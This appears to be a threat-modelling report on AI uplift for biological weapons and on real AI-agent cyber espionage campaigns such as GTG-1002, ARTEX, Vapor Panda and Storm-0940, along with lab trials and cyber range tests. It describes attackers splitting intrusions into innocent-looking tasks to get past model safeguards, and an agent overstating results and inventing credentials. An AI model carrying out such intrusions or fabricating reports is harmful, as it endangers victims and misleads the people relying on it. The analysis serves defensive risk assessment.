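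In Righetti's scheme, crossing a threshold would lower the barrier but not remove it. Discovery and laboratory work would go from hard to medium, and operational planning from medium to easy. Even if an AI system did all of this, its user would still have real work to do and could fail in several ways.

### What an agent adds to good advice

A chat model could provide all three kinds of help, but an agent could also do some of the work itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says that agents may lower the expertise people need to use existing biological methods, and that they may increase the maximum possible harm by allowing experts to do things that used to be impractical.

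The most general capability an agent adds is sustained planning. It can keep a list of unfinished tasks, notice that a delay in one affects another and revise the plan. The Frontier Model Forum expects that this could make an attack easier to carry out even where the science stays just as hard. On the UK institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models completed fewer than 5% in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. Such figures go out of date quickly, as the far longer runs in the institute's later cyber tests show.

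These were computer tasks, where an agent learns within seconds whether a command has worked. A biological project may involve days of waiting for a delivery or a culture, and the agent depends on a person to report what happened. If that person misreads a result, the agent will base its plans on wrong information. Long software runs are therefore evidence of persistence, but only weak evidence that an agent could manage a laboratory project through to completion.

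An agent might also help an attacker use scientific software. Specialised biological AI tools can predict or design properties of proteins and other molecules, but they usually require a user who can choose the right program, prepare the data and interpret the output. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how far seven agents could replace that user in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Many of the agents scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. All of them did worse when the question was part of a realistic design problem, even those that refused few or no questions.

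Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools on simple tasks. The agents could do this, but most weren't reliable, and they often failed because they handled data poorly or made mistakes when working alone. Adding more biological detail to the instructions didn't consistently help, so even an expert user might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told. The commercial models also refused many of the riskier requests, or had filters that blocked them, so the tests measured safeguards as well as ability.

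The UK institute saw a similar pattern in the design of plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. Agents could find the sequences they needed in online databases from a general description, but they struggled to put a complete design together in the correct order. The institute still thought this help might cut the work from weeks to days. That would save an expert considerable time, because an expert can spot and repair a faulty design, but a novice may never notice the fault.

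Remote and automated laboratories could most directly reduce the need for practical skill. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet, and robots or staff carry out the experiment, so a customer doesn't need steady hands or years of training. An agent might be able to write the instructions, read the results and order the next round. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could already operate some laboratory equipment. In July, the Frontier Model Forum still described coordinating whole workflows as something agents may be able to do in the near future.

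A cloud laboratory would make production easier for an attacker but detection harder to avoid. The laboratory's owner sees the order, knows who paid and can refuse the job, while someone working in a garage avoids this scrutiny. An analyst who counts only the gain in production will therefore overstate the uplift. The size of the drawback depends on whether the laboratory checks its customers and their experiments.

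### Can words replace practice?

How much an agent can help a novice depends largely on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. If the need for this skill is what protects society from biological weapons, better explanations will achieve little, even from a very good model. But AI may be removing the main barrier if most of the skill can be explained.

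Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They note that the Norwegian ultranationalist who attacked Oslo in 2011 did complex chemical work to make an explosive without formal training in the field, and that scientists have written down the steps for producing viruses in detail. From such examples they list what makes a technical project succeed, and find that language models can describe these elements in words. Three models from 2024 gave them what they judged to be accurate guidance through a complex virological procedure.

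Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that this view confuses having instructions with being able to carry them out. Ouagrham-Gormley's paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* distinguishes between tacit knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals may not know which of their habits make an experiment work. A team's shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and other knowledge is built into the way an organisation works. A novice with an AI coach has none of this knowledge and may be unable to tell good advice from a critical error.

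She also objects to the focus on making a pathogen, because a pathogen isn't yet a weapon. Producing it in quantity, stabilising it, testing it and disseminating it each require different skills, and a fault at one stage can ruin the work done at the others. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because people who keep secrets from one another learn slowly. She adds that even the threat of an inspection or police activity can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock.

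Her main historical example is a good test of both positions. A Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there couldn't produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. It took five years to achieve production, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

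Stepnogorsk had the documents, the samples and the backing of a state, but it did not succeed quickly. This is strong evidence that access to information does not amount to capability. It also shows that organisation is a separate barrier, because even a well-resourced programme couldn't simply move a working process from one place to another.

Unlike the factory's documents, an AI coach can answer questions. Some of the visiting scientists' help may have been explanation that a model could now give, perhaps from a photograph of a failed experiment. A lack of explanation is less likely to account for the three years of adaptation, because the experts had already arrived by then. An AI system might have suggested better experiments, but somebody would still have had to run them and wait for the results.

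Stepnogorsk was also trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, to a military standard. A small group trying to start an epidemic would need far less production, so several of the stages that troubled the Soviet programme would matter less. For Righetti's scenario, the precedent is good evidence of how difficult the laboratory work is, but much weaker evidence that it requires a large organisation.

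The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur can complete a difficult technical project alone, which is enough to refute the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument. But it has the opposite weakness, because amateurs who fail rarely become famous and so the case doesn't show how often they succeed. Making an explosive also differs from keeping an organism alive, where contamination can go unnoticed until the work is lost. Brent and McKelvey assessed the advice the models gave them, but didn't observe a beginner following it.

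Opinions from before 2025 may be out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biology, and studies at the time had found that the models gave little or no benefit. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Bengio and colleagues cite one model that outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, and they accept that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge.

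The safest assumption is that tacit knowledge slows attackers down but doesn't stop all of them. AI seems likely to help with what a patient expert could explain, but manual practice, local adaptation and teamwork still take time. A threat model should therefore estimate the barriers of practical skill and organisation separately, and lower the estimate for organisation only on evidence that AI helps groups work together over the whole pathway. Ouagrham-Gormley proposes gathering such evidence by observing scientists who already use AI in their experiments and recording where they get stuck and what the AI fails to solve.

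## How do AI agents carry out cyber espionage, and what have real campaigns shown?

AI agents can take part in every stage of cyber espionage because a spy can steal secrets entirely through computers, whereas a biological attack eventually requires someone to handle materials. Since September 2025, investigators have described several real espionage campaigns in which agents carried out much of the operation. Analysts have no comparable record of attackers using AI for CBRN misuse. However, most accounts of the espionage campaigns come from companies that sell AI or security products, and few victims have confirmed them.

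### Two vocabularies for an intrusion

Analysts need common names for the steps of an intrusion before they can work out which ones an agent has taken over. In 2011, researchers at the US defence company Lockheed Martin published the cyber kill chain, which divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponisation (preparing the means of attack), delivery, exploitation (using a weakness to get in), installation, command and control (directing the victim's machine from outside) and actions on objectives (for a spy, finding and copying secrets).

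ATT&CK, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, is a much more detailed public catalogue of what attackers have done. It separates tactics, the attacker's immediate goals, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. For example, getting passwords is a tactic, and searching files for them is one technique. ATT&CK doesn't put the steps in a fixed order, which suits real intrusions because a stolen password may open another machine, where the attacker starts searching again.

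MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* applies the catalogue to GTG-1002, the first large espionage campaign in which investigators found an agent carrying out most of the work. The entry lists about two dozen techniques, nearly all of which human hackers were using long before language models existed. The list alone would look like a fairly ordinary intrusion, so to find out what the agent changed, an analyst also has to record who carried out each step, how long it took and who approved it.

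### GTG-1002, phase by phase

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002, while MITRE describes the link to China only as "likely". The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

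The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. It tracked each attack and divided the work into small technical tasks, which copies of Claude carried out. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers commonly use, and Anthropic found that the group relied little on custom attack software. The group's own engineering went mainly into connecting the tools to the model.

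The table follows the six phases in Anthropic's account and adds the nearest ATT&CK tactics.

| Phase | Nearest ATT&CK tactics | The agent's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | None | Very little | Named the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance, discovery | Mapped systems at several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and testing a weakness | Resource development, initial access | Worked for 1–4 hours in one example | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in, in 2–10 minutes |
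| Moving through the network | Credential access, lateral movement | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting secrets | Collection, exfiltration | Searched, copied and sorted data for 2–6 hours in one example | Approved what to take, in 5–20 minutes |
| Records and handover | None | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

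In the two examples that give times, people accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the total time. Anthropic estimates that across the whole campaign, people contributed 10–20% of the effort and the AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, meaning the work of carrying out the attack. People still chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins, and what data to keep.

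An agent's share of the work can therefore differ greatly from its share of control. If a person approves three steps and an agent carries out 300, the agent has done 99% of the steps, but the break-in still depends on the person's approval.

Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests. At the peak, thousands of requests arrived at several per second, far too fast for a person typing. This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of autonomy, because a simple script can work just as quickly. Better evidence of autonomy is that Claude chose its next steps based on what it had just found, and could resume a campaign days later without a person reconstructing what had happened.

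### Few successes and some false ones

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, but the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic did not give an exact number; five would mean a success rate of about one in six.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its claimed results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

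Amazon had a similar problem a year later. Its decoy systems recorded attackers' agents in October and November 2026, but it couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). False claims can also waste defenders' time. After the developers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws in October 2026, security researchers had to check each of the hundreds of attack programs that appeared online, none of which worked.

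Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop GTG-1002 from starting its campaign. The individual tasks looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It later improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic didn't say how long the group had been active before detection, which is what another developer would most need to know to judge how well this kind of detection works.

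Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that others could look for in their own records. It also didn't explain how it estimated the AI's share of the work from request patterns. Since it could see only the use of Claude, it may have missed work that people did with other tools, which would make the AI's share look too high. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the case, because it argues in the same report that defenders should use AI.

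Later investigations by other companies found a similar division of labour, so the general picture is credible. But the 80–90% figure is one company's estimate for one campaign, not a measured constant that analysts can apply to other scenarios.

### A framework anyone could download

GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but by the autumn of 2026 attackers could download one called ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 had released it on the code-sharing site GitHub that July. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems and find weaknesses.

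ARTEX is a hacking framework that gives a language model access to a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. It contains no model of its own, so the user chooses one from Anthropic, OpenAI or many other suppliers. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October because of misuse, but copies and a commercial version remained in circulation. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, though they couldn't tell how many belonged to criminals or spies.

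CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the use of ARTEX by Vapor Panda, a group that the security company links to China. The group started using it on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, a single controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and US defence and semiconductor firms. The group mostly used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

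Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against such groups, said that a person hacking by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the rate could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the underground prices Google found for AI access, those tokens would cost between $140 and $35,000. Even the higher figure is well within the budget of an OC3 operation, which is one at the level of a well-known criminal group.

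A person was still directing the agents. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts with instructions in Chinese, some of which told the agents to look for machines without the company's security software. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 with login keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent relied on those keys to read mailboxes, and on further material from the operator to reach the internal network.

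### When speed helped and when it didn't

Microsoft found another Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations from September 2026. In several cases the group went from its first attempt to privileged access in under three hours. Most of its attempts failed, but Microsoft said, without giving a number, that the group secured lasting access at "many organizations".

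The best-known victim was ConnectWise, a software company whose Cloud Backup application had permission to access its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Storm-0940 obtained the application's credentials and used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments, making 2,900 attempts a minute. Customers had already authorised the application, so the attackers didn't need to trick anyone at each company into letting them in.

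The group was much less successful at guessing passwords. Between 10 and 14 October, its infrastructure automatically guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins, or about 460 per account, and no successes, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Automation made the guessing faster but didn't find a working password, whereas the stolen credentials gave the group access without guessing.

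A threat model should not assume that every attacker's successes will rise in proportion to speed. Extra attempts help when many targets share a weakness or when the attacker has a method that will work on some of them. They may achieve nothing against a well-protected login, and a burst of failures can alert the defenders.

### Counting the victims

Reports of these campaigns often mix organisations the attackers tried to break into with those they actually broke into. The table separates the two and gives the number of probable victims where an investigator has estimated it.

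| Campaign | Targeted | Probable victims | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | No estimate | "A handful" |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | About 140, including confirmed cases | 9 with confirmed activity after entry |
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | No estimate | At least 162 |

CrowdStrike told a reporter that roughly 70% of the targets in the Vapor Panda campaign were either confirmed victims or showed signs of a successful intrusion, though it had only moderate confidence in the second group. The nine cases meet a stricter standard, because CrowdStrike saw the attackers install a backdoor (a hidden way to return) or continue working inside. Depending on the standard, an analyst could calculate a success rate of roughly 70% or less than 5% from the same campaign. The true rate of entry probably lies in between, but nobody outside CrowdStrike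 can say where.

The count of 162 victims in the ConnectWise case comes from the security company Huntress, which identified access involving almost 1,000 corporate accounts and confirmed unauthorised entry in 162 of them, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). Microsoft said the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to 2,250 companies, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) points out, but Infobae's headline describes all of them as breached. The 162 confirmed entries imply a success rate of about 7%, rather than the headline's 100%.

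News outlets also disagreed about the FBI's alert of 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reported that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers, while IBTimes UK took the same figure to mean attempted access. Microsoft's wording is more reliable because the company investigated the campaign itself.

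A confirmed intrusion doesn't prove that the spies got what they wanted. Microsoft warned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean anyone saw or copied a customer's data. CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, a likely one at a third and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. But Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings. For espionage, the analyst also needs to count the victims who lost something valuable, and there are almost no figures on this for these campaigns.

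### Automating a phase and automating a campaign

Published statements about autonomy appear to conflict. In November 2025, Anthropic called GTG-1002 the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". In September 2026, Google said that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Two months later, it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and use of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

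These claims are compatible if "autonomous" refers to different amounts of the attack. In GTG-1002, an agent did most of the work in most phases, but people controlled the move from each phase to the next. Google's November finding concerned a shorter part of an attack that ran without human involvement. Help Net Security reported that one attacker had a system that compared web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw that the update fixed, wrote an attack and ran it. Google found the system on an exposed server that also held stolen data. This doesn't show that agents chose the operation's purpose or decided what to do with the data.

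Attackers in other cases have automated different parts of their operations. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident-response team investigated an attacker who used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. According to Help Net Security, the agents searched for weaknesses and fixed problems by themselves, but they were following a person's prompt and instructions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an operator whose agent found targets and started attacks without help, but the attacks with confirmed effects were the ones the operator carried out by hand.

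Kaspersky, another security company, found the reverse order in a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a program that took commands from an AI model. The program secured its position within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved between machines, collected credentials and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers gained full administrative control three to four days after installing the program.

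To run an espionage campaign fully autonomously, an agent would have to choose targets that serve a government's interests, break into their systems, recognise which secrets matter and decide when to stop or hide, all without a person approving the steps. No public case has shown this. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews there was still no evidence of hacking without any human involvement.

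Nambiar dismissed the Vapor Panda campaign as a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. Meyers called it the first time CrowdStrike had seen a state group use agents on this scale. Both may be right, since a state-linked group can run a crude operation.

Human approval may limit the scale of a campaign less than it seems. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent worked for 2–6 hours and a person spent 5–20 minutes reviewing the results. At those rates, one person could in theory supervise 6 to 72 such tasks at once. Real operators would manage fewer, because they lose time switching between targets and checking false claims. Still, National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's judgment that ARTEX probably lets one operator try more techniques on more targets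 than they could by hand.

### What belongs in the threat model now

AI has most clearly changed the number of attempts and the time each one takes, while the methods are mostly familiar. Kaspersky concluded that AI doesn't yet create fundamentally new problems for detection, because attackers still perform the same actions on the victim's computer. Google also said that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". An analyst can therefore keep most of an existing espionage pathway and revise the number of targets, the duration of each phase and the number of people required.

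CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks that used AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. The increase suggests that attackers are adopting agents quickly, though part of it may come from investigators learning what to look for.

Greater scale can also make new targets worthwhile. The FBI said that ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and connections to other companies. A team of human spies might not have time to examine a ministry's smaller suppliers, but agents can check them all. A threat model that includes only the ministry would miss attacks that come through a supplier.

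Detection is also less useful when an attack moves quickly. The FBI described ARTEX traffic as noisy enough to trigger alerts, but warned that defenders have little time to respond. If an intruder gains privileged access in three hours, an alert that someone reads the next morning can only help with the clean-up. Analysts should therefore estimate both how likely defenders are to receive an alert and how quickly they can act on it.

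Spies who want to stay in a network for months could accept a noisy break-in and work more quietly afterwards, and GTG-1002 may have done something similar when it passed access to other teams. The break-in and the long stay would then need separate estimates of the chance of detection. Vapor Panda's search for machines without security software also shows that people can direct noisy agents towards unmonitored machines.

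It is less clear how much agents help people who couldn't hack before. The FBI said that ARTEX allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations. But both Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 had been active since 2021, so their campaigns mainly show what experienced groups gain. Criminal cases are more relevant. In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, and the theft of about 8.2 million records, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). But the number of victims isn't a measure of the suspects' skill, so this is weak evidence that agents help novices.

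Whether a developer can stop attackers depends partly on which model they use. Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 and close its accounts because the group depended on Claude. ARTEX users can change suppliers, and the FBI found that most of the attackers' systems it analysed used Chinese models. DeepSeek's faster, cheaper models were the most popular, partly for their price and partly because they had no visible safeguards against this kind of work. DeepSeek may be able to stop attackers who use its own service, but not those who run a downloaded copy.

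When a company assesses the marginal risk of releasing a new model, the baseline now includes ARTEX with a DeepSeek model. The marginal risk depends on whether the new model would make attacks more reliable, quieter or less dependent on people than that combination already does.

All these estimates come from an uneven sample of attackers. CrowdStrike obtained its transcripts because Vapor Panda's controller sometimes exposed its files to the internet, and Google also found the automated exploit system on an exposed server. More careful groups may use agents without leaving such records. The known campaigns are therefore good evidence of what attackers can already do, but a poor basis for estimating how noisy a typical attacker is or how much human help that attacker needs.

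## What do tests and trials show about how much AI helps an attacker?

Real campaigns show what attackers did with AI, but nobody can rerun them without it. To measure uplift, researchers have to give the same work to people with AI and to similar people without it. Few published tests do this. Most cover something easier to measure, such as how many exam questions a model answers correctly, and the analyst must then judge how much such a model would help an attacker.

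### Five kinds of evidence

The table starts with the evidence that is furthest from real uplift.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | Whether a model has the knowledge | Whether anyone could put it to use |
| Planning exercises | Whether people write better plans with AI | Whether the plans would work |
| Agent tasks | Whether an agent can finish a piece of computer work alone | Whether it could do so against real obstacles |
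| Controlled trials with people | How much AI changes what people achieve | Whether the result holds for other people and newer models |
| Incidents | That real attackers use AI, and how | What they would have achieved without it |

Question benchmarks are most informative when a model does badly, because a model that can't answer basic questions about virology probably can't coach a novice in it either. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that developers used to rely on such failures to help rule out risks. Models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer use those benchmarks this way.

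Real incidents are the most realistic evidence, but they have no comparison group, and in biology there are almost none to study. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or running unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent. That doesn't cover people who used a chatbot to plan an attack, since they might leave no public trace.

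The categories overlap. A planning exercise with a comparison group is also a controlled trial, although it tests only the plan.

### Biology on a screen

The largest gains appear when people do biology on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio alone doesn't show how competent they became, because a rise in accuracy from 5% to 21% would produce roughly the same figure as a rise from 20% to 83%.

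Anthropic tested people with far more training and reported the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's safety tests. The company gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons expertise, 16 hours each to write a complete procedure for producing a difficult virus whose recovery other scientists had already published. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

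| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But even their best procedure contained two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic had set fewer than 1.8 critical failures as its threshold for a notable result. An expert might be able to find and repair such failures in the laboratory, but the trial didn't test this.

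Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5. The schedule could explain the difference, because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Chance could also explain it, because each group had ten people. The same caution applies to the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model sometimes elaborated on an unworkable idea without challenging it.

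Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it gave specific advice and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to asking a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists found that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly because people can't spot errors outside their own field, which is a problem for any test that relies on users' opinions.

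Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its results measure the total help from modern AI but can't show how much Mythos Preview adds to models an attacker could already use.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were turned off.

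The participants had five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from an inventory. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain the gap. They also got further on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got through.

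Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Values below 1 mean that AI made success less likely, and the estimated probability that AI improved the chance of success was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, so cubing 1.42 to get nearly 2.9 would exaggerate the effect on the whole sequence.

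The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests, because it could have missed an increase large enough to matter. Righetti's threshold for laboratory coaching, for example, was a rise of ten percentage points in the completion rate. If 6.6% succeed without AI, a rise to 16.6% would multiply the odds of success by about 2.8. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a threefold increase in the odds, so it would have missed the slightly smaller ten-point rise more than a quarter of the time.

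When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups, respectively. All of them overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much the AI would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

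An attacker's task would be harder than the participants' in some ways, because an attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project. But the participants couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had at most 156 hours, whereas an attacker could take a year.

### Why screen and laboratory results differ

The interval for the laboratory tasks ends at 2.62, and the interval for Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks starts at 2.63. The two aren't directly comparable, because one measures the chance of completing a task and the other measures accuracy, but the contrast still needs explaining.

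This is partly because experts write the benchmark questions, using the correct terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues also suggest that people learn some skills better by watching. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users lost confidence in their models over the weeks.

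Bad advice also played a larger part than the first analysis indicated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, working with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a group that writes biosecurity tests for AI models. The task begins with choosing components, which a person can do entirely on a computer.

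Much of what looked like a lack of practical skill in the original analysis was a failure of computer work, which AI should be good at. That analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right components, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right components and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

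Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes agents that outperform the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks. A trial with current models could therefore find more uplift than the 2025 trial did, but no comparable public trial of 2026 models appears to exist.

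The trial also gives some support to people who doubt that inexperience is much protection. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that people normally learn from a mentor. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But the low completion rate for the core tasks suggests that needing several basic skills can still be a serious barrier, at least over eight weeks.

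### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber tests can be more realistic than biology tests, because researchers can build a network and let an agent attack it. AISI calls its simulated networks "ranges". One of them, The Last Ones, involves the 32-step attack that AISI also used to test open-weight models. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then tested a later version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

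Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in total, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. Researchers estimate how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for leading models, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better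 than either trend predicted.

AISI can no longer measure this trend well for the most capable models, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

Models have beaten the hardest range just as quickly. Both Astra models took over this well-secured network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the designers hadn't planted a way in, so the agents had to find their own, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and GPT-6.2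 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours. A test that one model always fails and the next always passes shows that ability has increased, but not by how much.

None of these tests compares human hackers with and without AI, so they measure an agent's ability, and uplift has to be inferred from it. A novice who can't hack would almost never complete such an attack alone, so the agent's success rate is close to the uplift. But a professional team might already succeed most of the time, and then the agent's success rate is a poor measure of how much it would help them.

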